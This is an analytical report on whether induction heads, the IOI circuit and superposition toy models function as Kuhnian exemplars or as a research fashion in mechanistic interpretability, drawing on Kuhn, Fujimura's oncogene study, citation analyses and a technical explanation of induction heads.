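# Reuse of induction heads, the IOI circuit and superposition toy models as evidence of a shared paradigm in mechanistic interpretability

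## What makes a result an exemplar, and how a research fashion differs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and people can't understand them simply by reading them. Researchers try to turn some of those numbers into a description of a procedure that a person can follow and check.

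Later papers in mechanistic interpretability borrowed heavily from three results from 2021 and 2022. The first is induction heads, which are components that spot a repeated word and predict what came after it last time. The second is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The third is a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that stores more properties than it has dimensions. Researchers may have reused these results as solved problems from which they learned to solve others. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called such a solution a paradigm in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and renamed it an exemplar in a 1969 postscript. Or the reuse may reflect a fashion, in which many researchers moved to a new topic partly because others were moving, and citations accumulated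 as a result. Both explanations predict much of the same evidence, so telling them apart takes some care.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small) for each position in the text. This vector is the residual stream. The components sit in layers, and each one reads from the residual stream and adds its output back, so that if x is the vector on entering a layer, the vector on leaving it is

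x + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP layer).

An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then brings a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information at each position separately. Because every component only adds to the vector at a position, a researcher can write the final vector as a sum and examine each component's contribution.

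Activations are the numbers a network computes on a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, though researchers dispute the exact definition. One example might be that the text is in French. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

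Such a claim needs an experiment, and ablation is the cruder kind. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measures how much the behaviour degrades. A large drop suggests that the model needed the component, but it may only mean that the rest of the network received values unlike any that occurred in training.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value that the same component had on a different input. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations, then runs the Italian prompt again while overwriting one attention head's output with the stored French one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Let d be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A common score is

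(d_patched − d_Italy) / (d_France − d_Italy),

which is 0 if the overwriting changed nothing and 1 if that single replacement carried the model all the way to its French answer. Repeating this for every head and position gives a map of where the information that distinguishes the two prompts travels. The map depends on the pair of prompts. A head that does the same thing for both, such as registering that the question is about a capital, scores zero however much the answer depends on it.

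### Kuhn's two senses of "paradigm"

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely from the start. He reported that a sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman, had found at least twenty-two different senses of it in his 1962 book. He attributed most of the differences to inconsistent style and kept two senses.

Kuhn renamed the broad sense of "paradigm" the disciplinary matrix, by which he meant everything the members of a research community share that explains why they understand one another and mostly agree in their judgments. It includes symbolic generalisations such as f = ma, models, values such as a preference for accurate and quantitative predictions, and exemplars. Models range from convictions about what exists to helpful analogies, such as gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. Exemplars, the narrow sense of "paradigm", are the concrete problem-solutions that students meet in laboratories,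 examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, together with some that working scientists meet in journals.

Kuhn thought the narrow sense was the deeper one, because an exemplar can teach what explicit rules cannot. He called Newton's second law, f = ma, a "law-sketch". For a falling body it becomes mg = m d²s/dt². For a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt², and for a gyroscope it takes a form that is hard to recognize as related to the original. Students have no rule for getting from the sketch to the version that a new situation needs. They regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems, and they overcome this difficulty when they see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved.

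His historical case shows the same thing among professionals. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on a second slope, whatever the steepness, and he learned to see this as the same situation as a pendulum with a point for a bob. Christiaan Huygens wanted to treat a real pendulum, whose parts would swing at different rates if they were free. He imagined it as many of Galileo's point-pendulums tied together, then released from one another in mid-swing. Each point would rise as far as its own speed allowed, but their common centre of gravity could rise only to the height from which it had fallen. In modern notation, a point of mass m at distance r from the pivot, turning at angular speed ω, can rise by r²ω²/2g. Setting the average rise equal to the fall of the centre of gravity gives the length of the simple pendulum with the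 same period as the body: L = Σmr²/Σmr. For a uniform rod hung from one end, L is two-thirds of the rod's length.

Daniel Bernoulli then found a way to treat water running out of a hole like Huygens's pendulum. As a little water leaves the tank, the centre of gravity of all the water drops slightly. If each particle then moved upward separately, as far as its speed would take it, the common centre of gravity would have to rise by the same amount. In a wide tank, where only the escaping water moves appreciably, water leaving at depth h has in effect fallen by h, and at speed v it could climb v²/2g. Setting these heights equal gives v = √(2gh), the speed that earlier workers had long sought.

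One law, stated in the eighteenth century as "Actual descent equals potential ascent," covers all three problems. Kuhn calls that sentence "virtually impotent" by itself. Someone who knew the words but none of the problems would not know what to count as a descent or an ascent in a tank of water, whereas Bernoulli could use the pendulum as a guide.

Kuhn compares a scientific paradigm to a court decision in the common law, which later cases extend and sharpen under new conditions, rather than to a grammatical paradigm such as *amo, amas, amat*, which is a pattern to repeat with other verbs. Mere repetition of a result is therefore poor evidence that it is an exemplar. Kuhn also holds that scientists can agree that a problem has been solved while disagreeing, sometimes without noticing, about what makes the solution a good one. In interpretability, continuing disagreement over what a "feature"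 is therefore does not by itself disqualify results that use the word from being exemplars.

### Normal science and what comes before it

Kuhn uses "normal science" to mean "research firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts for a time as its foundation. Such an achievement has to be unusual enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Kuhn calls these problems puzzles because, as with a jigsaw, a solution surely exists, rules limit what counts as one, and failure reflects on the solver.

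A field lacks this common footing before it has a paradigm. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, did the most to persuade electricians to accept his theory, although the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. A paradigm has to look better than its competitors but does not have to explain everything, and on Kuhn's account its success is at first largely a promise.

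In 1969 Kuhn revised this picture. He now held that competing schools have paradigms too, but that a mature field has a different kind, which gives researchers challenging puzzles, clues to solving them and near certainty that a clever practitioner will succeed. He also argued that a paradigm governs a group of people before it governs a subject, and guessed that a typical group has perhaps a hundred members. So a result may be an exemplar for one small community while neighbouring researchers ignore it. And because competing schools also have paradigms, finding exemplars in interpretability would not settle whether the field has left its pre-paradigm stage, which its own members dispute.

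### A bandwagon in cancer research

Many scientists can also adopt the same approach for reasons that have little to do with its merits as a model. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a case in the United States in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988). She interviewed researchers, students, technicians and funders, sat in on courses, and observed work in university and company laboratories. She defines a bandwagon as a situation in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem.

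This approach held that cancer arises when certain normal genes, called proto-oncogenes, turn into cancer-causing oncogenes. The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this twelvefold rise in the number of projects may be due to relabelling, because the agency created the category only in 1983. But Fujimura reports that the agency's support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

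Her explanation relies on what she calls a package, a theory joined to a set of techniques standard enough to reduce personal judgment and trial and error. Biologists used the oncogene theory to decide which genes to manipulate and how to interpret the results, and recombinant DNA methods to cut, copy and splice the genes. By 1982 there were "cookbook" manuals. A non-profit repository sent out gene probes for little more than the cost of shipping. One laboratory had given the repository its stock because handling requests had become a full-time job for a technician. A newcomer could therefore set up cheaply and publish soon.

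Career incentives also drew researchers in. A graduate student told Fujimura that his professor had said, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior investigator complained that a new assistant professor needs preliminary data fast, and so "goes to the bandwagon" and adds a little to a well-studied area. Fujimura concludes that by 1984 researchers were joining primarily because it was a bandwagon. Jobs, suppliers, grants and trained staff were all in place, and each researcher who joined made it more likely that others would.

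None of this shows that the oncogene theory was wrong. Fujimura does not judge its truth, and she remarks that the package gave researchers a fairly direct way to construct feasible problems, or what Kuhn would call "normal science". There is weak evidence that the theory held up. The publisher's blurb for her later book, *Crafting Science*, describes proto-oncogenes as DNA "now thought to make normal cells cancerous". *What Causes Cancer* (Bishop, 2003), an essay by one of the theory's leading early advocates, was still setting out a genetic understanding of the disease two decades after the surge began. The argument does not depend on this evidence, because a bandwagon explains how fast researchers adopt a package but not how they work afterwards, and a sound package can spread this way as easily as an unsound one.

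A steep rise in citations cannot show whether a result is an exemplar or a research fashion. Kuhn suggested that a shift in what research reports cite might indicate a scientific revolution, but a fashion would also shift citations.

### Five tests

Neither Kuhn nor Fujimura gives a checklist for telling an exemplar from a research fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* comes nearest, listing three functions of an exemplar: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to approach them, and is the standard for judging proposed solutions. The tests below build on that list and on Kuhn and Fujimura, but their form as practical tests is original to this report.

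1. Researchers solve new problems by modelling them on the old solution. Bernoulli's tank is the pattern, and the mark to look for is adaptation, where someone had to work out what plays the part of the pendulum. If fashion were the whole story, papers would mention the original in the introduction and then carry on as their authors always had, or would rerun its procedure on the next item in line. One oncogene researcher described his work to Fujimura as obvious steps: identify the protein, clone the gene, sequence it. A recipe like that fits either account.

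2. Researchers judge later work by the standards the original set. Many in the seventeenth century thought Newton's gravitation a poor explanation because it acted at a distance with no mechanism. Once it had become the model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, nobody held the same gap against Coulomb's law of electrical attraction, and the resemblance between the two equations counted in Coulomb's favour. Under a fashion, authority comes from elsewhere: from prestigious instruments, from speed, from what journals will print. Critics who fault the original by a stricter version of its own standard are evidence for an exemplar, since Kuhn expects later work to specify a paradigm more stringently.

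3. Students learn the result by doing it as an exercise. Kuhn holds that a student who works such problems is learning about nature, and is not just practising a theory already known. A fashion would instead produce training in marketable tools, with the founding result as background reading. This test separates the hypotheses poorly. Bandwagons have manuals and trainees as well: in a story Fujimura repeats, a student with no experience of DNA sequencing worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months, and then finished the whole molecule for his thesis. Exercises in which students rework the original problem count for something, and general instruction in the tools for much less.

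4. Researchers work on failures as puzzles. For some sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law, and hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the fault lay in the mathematics of the application. In a fashion, by contrast, people who hit a failure leave. The graduate student who had followed the funding told Fujimura that if the work proved insignificant, "you can always change later." Silence is harder to read, because normal science also drops awkward results: Kuhn's eighteenth-century electricians paid little attention to measurements of electrical attraction made with pan balances, which gave no consistent pattern. What counts is a paper that takes up a specific failure and tries to repair it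 with the same tools.

5. Use continues after the originators move on. Kuhn asks only that a paradigm attract an enduring group of adherents, so the condition about originators is an addition. It guards against mistaking one active laboratory for a community. A fashion should fade when its leaders and its money go. The National Cancer Institute's heavily funded programme on cancer viruses drew a damning review in 1974, and its leaders decided in 1980 to break it up; many tumour virologists, Fujimura reports, then turned to oncogenes. But equipment, posts and habits can also keep an approach going for years after enthusiasm has cooled, and a real exemplar can give way to a better one. Persistence and decline are each only modest evidence, especially for results that date from 2021 and 2022.

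### Three forms of reuse

Applying the tests means checking whether a later paper reused the earlier one's method, setting or template. Method reuse is applying a procedure from the original result to something else, as when a researcher takes activation patching from a study of one behaviour and uses it on another. Setting reuse is working on the same task, model or synthetic data as the original. Template reuse is posing and solving a new problem in the form of the old one. Bernoulli's work on the tank was template reuse. He took from Huygens a way of dividing a moving body into parts and comparing how far they fall with how far they could rise, and he didn't need Huygens's apparatus or numbers to use it.

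Template reuse is the most direct evidence that a result is an exemplar. Method reuse is weaker evidence, because a tool can spread among people who share little else. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century relied on the combining weights from John Dalton's atomic theory while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed, and Kuhn regards this as normal. Setting reuse is ambiguous, because a paper may return to an old task either to find out whether the original answer was right, which is close to treating the task as a puzzle, or because the published answer provides a convenient check on a new tool.

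One paper can do several of these at once, and a citation count does not show which. Someone who tests an automated form of patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small reuses a method and a setting. Someone who picks an unexplained behaviour, isolates a small set of attention heads, and argues for them with the kinds of evidence the IOI study used reuses a method and a template.

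## What counts of papers and citations show

Research on mechanistic interpretability has grown quickly from a very small base. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Over the same years, the count for "explainable artificial intelligence", the wider effort to explain what AI systems do, rose from 934 to 1,274 and then 1,963. The count for mechanistic interpretability grew almost eightfold, but in 2024 it was still little more than 1% of the count for explainable artificial intelligence, which had doubled.

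These figures are doubtful. Elsewhere, the review attributes the 23 papers from 2024 to a narrower search that added "machine learning" to the phrase. It also reports that the phrase alone returned 24 papers on 17 April 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 35 over three years.

A keyword search also misses many researchers whose work fits the description but who never use the phrase, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out. Much of the field's work appeared on blogs and forums that the databases do not list. Anthropic put both the induction-heads paper and the superposition paper on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. An index of journals and proceedings does not include such web articles, or preprints that were never published in a journal or proceedings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka did include preprints for Scopus, a similar index, and they report notable growth since 2020.

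Counts can also be too high. Biologists and physicists have long called their explanations mechanistic, and most of the hits in PubMed, a medical database, had nothing to do with the inside of a neural network. Researchers were already using probing (training a simple classifier on a network's activations to find out what information they hold) before mechanistic interpretability existed, and many now class it as a mechanistic method. Some of the growth may therefore be older work under a newer name, and the same doubt applies to the oncogene grant totals in Fujimura's study.

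Even a perfect count of papers would not show what later papers took from earlier ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include both the IOI study and the toy model of superposition in their list of eleven milestones of the field. But their entry on the IOI study credits it with a method, path patching, and does not mention the circuit itself. Path patching is a form of activation patching that follows an effect along particular connections.

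### A citation graph of language research

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted citations on a much larger scale to find out how far interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing (NLP). They started with 9,248 papers presented between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They then added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. In the spring of 2024 they surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

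Both conferences sort submissions into tracks. The "interpretability and analysis" track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper from the same conferences.

Most of those citations came from outside the track. Mosbach and colleagues had to use a classifier to assign most papers in the graph to a track, and in a hand check of 556 papers it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. So they repeated the test on conference papers whose tracks they knew. In that test, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37%) came from other interpretability papers. This is evidence against a closed circle of researchers citing one another, but not against a fashion,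 since a fashion also draws in outsiders.

In the survey, 91% of respondents who worked on interpretability said it had given them research ideas, as did 60% of those who did not work on it. Most respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability work, but not impossible. Those who read and used this work most rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

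These findings are now dated, and very few of them concern the three results. Mosbach and colleagues define interpretability and analysis to include studies of bias, robustness and training as well as circuits. Their starting set included none of the three original papers, because the IOI study appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the other two on Anthropic's site. Survey respondents named 29 papers more than once as influences on their own work, and mechanistic interpretability was a theme of five. Mosbach and colleagues mention the IOI study once, as an influential paper that moves beyond toy models. They also asked respondents how often they used concepts from interpretability in their daily work, giving induction heads, probing, the residual stream and causal interventions as examples. The median interpretability researcher answered "often", but we can't tell which of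 these concepts that researcher had in mind.

### What a citation can mean

A researcher may cite a paper to acknowledge that it exists, to borrow its procedure, to compare results on the same task, or to argue that it is wrong. A citation count combines all of these. Mosbach and colleagues did some citation-function coding, which sorts citations by purpose, using automatic labels from Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine that supplied their data. Influential interpretability papers were cited mostly for background, then for methods, and least for comparing results. The most-cited papers in the whole citation graph, many of which introduce datasets or models, were cited mostly for methods.

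If the three results follow the same pattern, most of their citations are not evidence of reuse, though the results could still have had considerable influence. Among 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method.

Semantic Scholar's three labels are too coarse for the question about exemplars. A citation could be labelled "method" whether the citing paper reuses the original's setting or its template. Disagreement has no label and would need two, one for critics who apply the original's standard more strictly and one for critics who reject that standard.

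Background citations deserve a closer look before they are discarded. The information scientist Henry Small argued in *Cited Documents as Concept Symbols* (1978) that a much-cited paper comes to stand for an idea, and that authors cite it much as they would use a word. A reference to the IOI paper may mean little more than "language models contain circuits that people can find". We would expect researchers to agree on what a paper stands for if it is an exemplar, but they could also agree on the meaning of a slogan, so agreement alone doesn't show that the paper is an exemplar.

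Heavy reuse of one task is also ordinary in machine learning. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, found that machine learning research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Sharing a dataset lets researchers compare results, which is reason enough to use it even if the paper that introduced it didn't teach them how to solve problems. So if the IOI task works as a dataset, with a fixed form and a known answer, researchers would keep returning to it even without a shared paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

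### Three citing papers, coded

Three papers from 2026 show how the coding works. Each cites the IOI study, and a citation count treats them alike.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, of which it completed 79.7% correctly. To look for internal differences between the failures and the successes, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The direction most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" as the object, and on 19 of the other 255.

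To test whether the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the model's choice of name, the two authors removed the direction for that sense from the activations. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated new prompts with five random seeds, the failure rate on "keys" remained high, but this direction ranked first in only one run.

In the citing passage, Moghadasi and Ghaderi call IOI "the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small". They give practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there is a published circuit to compare with. This is setting reuse, because they use the same task and model to ask a question that the original did not ask, and they propose no circuit of their own. Their finding is still relevant to the setting, since by their account the IOI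 literature treats the objects as interchangeable.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) propose a way of finding circuits without ablation or patching. They hypothesize that the vector a model computes for an answer word on its own already points along the directions that the circuit's components write when they produce that word. They compared their method with existing ones on IOI, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, using four small language models, and they describe these tasks as "established". This should be coded as benchmark use, the kind of setting reuse in which an old task is used to score a new tool.

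Saurez and colleagues use the IOI study in two other ways. They cite it as background for the claim that circuits are stable structures in a model's weights. They also check their scores against the roles that the study assigned to particular attention heads, treating the published circuit as the correct answer. A coder who allowed one label per paper would record only one of these three uses. The reference list also includes the IOI study twice, as a 2022 preprint and as a 2023 conference paper, so a database that fails to merge the versions would record two citations.

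The third example is a graduate textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*. Its chapter on mechanistic interpretability calls the IOI study "the standard for manual tracing" and heads its account of induction heads "The Prototypical Circuit". Both phrases fit Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, but the book is coded as a background mention because it describes the two results without building on them. Its four practical case studies have students train a chatbot, test reasoning on games, coordinate diagnostic agents and simulate societies, so the chapter's praise is little evidence that students learn either result by working through it.

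The textbook and *Circuit Fingerprints* also disagree about what the IOI study found. Van Duijn and colleagues count 26 attention heads in the circuit, as the original study does, while Saurez and colleagues write that 15 heads are critical to it. Authors can share a concept symbol without agreeing on the details a researcher would need to copy the solution.

Three hand-picked papers illustrate the coding and estimate nothing about the rest. None of them is template reuse.

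### A count that could separate exemplar from fashion

A study designed to measure reuse would begin with everything that cites any of the three results, including preprints and forum posts, after merging duplicate versions. Two people would independently code each sampled paper from its citing passages and methods, giving it as many codes as apply. The scale is manageable, since Mosbach and colleagues coded 556 papers by theme with more than 90% agreement. But they worked from titles and abstracts, which would seldom reveal template reuse. The coders would also note what researchers had to work out afresh in each template-reuse paper, to distinguish adaptation from following a recipe.

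A sample of about 200 papers from an early period and 200 from a late one would give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of template reuse from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. A falling share would not necessarily mean that fewer people were solving problems on the old pattern. If yearly citations rise from 50 to 200 while the number of papers reusing the template stays at ten a year, the share drops from 20% to 5%.

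The harder part is the comparison, since a popular topic lifts every paper in it. Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CAUSALCITE*, deal with this by asking how a follow-up paper would have fared without the earlier paper it built on. They compare it with up to ten papers from the same year on similar subjects that do not descend from the earlier one. The estimated effect is

y − Σ wᵢyᵢ,

where y is the logarithm (base 10) of the follow-up's citations, yᵢ is the same for each matched paper, and the weights wᵢ are larger for closer matches and sum to 1. A follow-up with 100 citations whose matches average 1.7 on this scale, or about 50 citations, scores 0.3.

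Matching papers on topic is worth adopting, but the rest of the method transfers poorly. Most papers on circuits cite the IOI study or something that cites it, so in such a small field few papers are left to match. The measure of success is also a citation count, which a fashion would inflate.

*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in publications on a topic after an event and subtracts the change in other publications over the same period. Applied to deep learning, with 2012 as the event, this gives a relative increase of 42% in computer vision and 35% in NLP. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event, and most of the research fields examined in the paper failed its check of that assumption. The method would work even less well for mechanistic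 interpretability, because the field had hardly any earlier trend to compare with and the three results arrived too close together for a before-and-after comparison to separate their effects.

A more promising control group is other interpretability papers of the same age with similar citation totals. If researchers use those papers as templates at the same rate, the three results are well known but not special. If they use the three clearly more often, and much of that reuse comes from researchers with no tie to the original teams, fashion becomes a poor explanation. The most informative years would be those after attention moved to a newer topic, when template reuse would either decline along with the background mentions or continue in papers on the newer topic.

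## Induction heads and the work modelled on them

Coding each citing paper separately can miss template reuse that builds up over several years. Induction heads are a good place to look for this reuse because they are the oldest of the three results and the easiest to state.

### How an induction head works

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions the Dursleys several times. A language model's tokenizer may split the name into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has already appeared once and the text has just reached "urs" again. If "urs" is A and "leys" is B, the text so far has the form A B … A, and the correct next token is B. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict it.

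1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends to the position just before it. It adds to B's residual stream a record that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at B's position matches, so the head gives that position most of its attention.
3. The induction head copies what it reads there. It adds a vector to the current position that raises the logit of B.

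The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it works even on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. It also causes a characteristic mistake. Both times "Mrs" appears early in the paragraph, "Dursley" comes next, so at the "Mrs" of the later "Mrs Potter", a model with induction heads puts too much probability on "D" as the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this mechanism at Anthropic, an AI company. They studied very small transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. An attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, and they showed that these act only in pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual-stream vector at position i. The attention that position i gives to an earlier position j is

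Aᵢⱼ = softmax(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,

and softmax turns the scores for all the available positions into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds to position i the vector

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

The QK matrix determines which positions the head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it reads from a position. A researcher can therefore hold the attention weights fixed and study the OV matrix separately as a linear map.

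In a one-layer model, this gives a complete description. Multiplying each matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding (the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits) gives a table with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The largest entries are often readable, and they explain some odd errors. One head attended from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raised the logits of "mind" and "bay", which made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The OV matrix's output does not depend on which preposition is attending, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

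A one-layer model cannot contain an induction head of this kind. Its attention scores depend only on the token doing the attending and the token attended to, while induction needs the score to depend on the token *before* the one attended to. An earlier head has to move that information first. Write e_A and e_B for the embeddings of A and B. After the previous-token head has acted, the vector at B's position is roughly e_B + W_OV(prev) e_A, so the induction head's score for that position contains the term

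e_Aᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) e_A.

This term is large if the product of the two matrices pairs tokens with themselves. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition the earlier head changes the query, and in V-composition it changes the vector that the later head copies. Two V-composed heads act as one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Ablating all the virtual heads together made little difference in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

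Elhage and colleagues then tested the account in two ways. First, they fed the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, which made ordinary word statistics useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. Second, they checked the weights. A matrix M that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because Mv = λv with λ positive means that a combination of tokens v raises the logits of that same combination. The OV matrices of the induction heads had this property, and so did the K-composition term. Elhage and colleagues point out that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it, since some matrices with only positive eigenvalues still lower the logits of particular tokens they receive.

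### From a small circuit to a claim about language models

Three months later, many of the same people proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many other researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and some later disagreements come from this difference.

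The first line of evidence is timing. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, saving copies of each during training. In every model with more than one layer, the gap in loss between token positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 until roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. At that gap, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

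Two things can happen at once without either causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets α and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The blend gives a head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply, so even one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. This is a good experiment, because the hypothesis implied a specific result that nobody would otherwise have had much reason to expect.

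The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Olsson et al. first froze the attention patterns so that removing one head did not change where later heads attended. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the result only suggestive in small models with MLP layers, because heads and MLP layers can interact in ways that single ablations do not separate.

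The six larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, were not ablated because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. Each also had only 14 or 15 saved copies instead of 200, which makes it harder to tell whether two changes happened at the same time. One head in these models, which copied random sequences as an induction head should, also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lists of phrases such as "January bird", each followed by a number that marked its type. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier phrases of the same type, so from "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". These few examples make the hypothesis plausible but don't show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

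Olsson and colleagues graded each argument by model size and described the whole as a "circumstantial case". For the claim that induction heads account for "most" in-context learning, they rated the evidence on large models medium and correlational. The alternative they took most seriously was that large models form many other kinds of composed heads in the same window of training, and that these together account for more in-context learning than induction heads do.

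They invited outside researchers to comment, and two of them reported replications alongside the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a simple rule for matching A B … A avoided about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. So the textbook account describes the previous-token head almost completely but leaves about a quarter of what the induction head does unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

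### Scores that detect the heads

The eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used is much harder to apply to models with many layers and MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore redefined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, and gave every head two scores. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly the head attends to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

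Later researchers took over the prefix-matching score almost unchanged. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, repeat a random sequence of n tokens once and compute

(1/n) Σ A(i, i − n + 1), summed over positions i from n + 1 to 2n.

With n = 50, position 51 holds the first token again, and the formula measures how much attention the head directs from there to position 2. A score of 0.85 means the head directs 85% of its attention, on average, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Aoyama and colleagues took the length of 50 from a widely used software library, so a newcomer can compute the score without knowing why anyone chose that length.

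A bandwagon would also produce this kind of method reuse. Like the gene probes in Fujimura's study, the prefix-matching score is standard, needs few resources and is ready to apply to the next model. It also detects a behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way of doing induction, based on Q-composition. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its *position* to the current token, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Both kinds of head would score highly. A high score therefore shows that a head behaves like the original, but a paper would need to examine the composition to show that the head is built the same way.

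### Studies of when and why the heads form

It was unclear why induction heads form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues recommended this question to other researchers as a starting point because it can be studied in small models and within a short stretch of training. Tom Lieberum, an outside commentator, had already found that a model could learn induction on synthetic text with a context of only 4 tokens. He suggested that the minimum context depends on how useful induction is for a given dataset rather than on the model.

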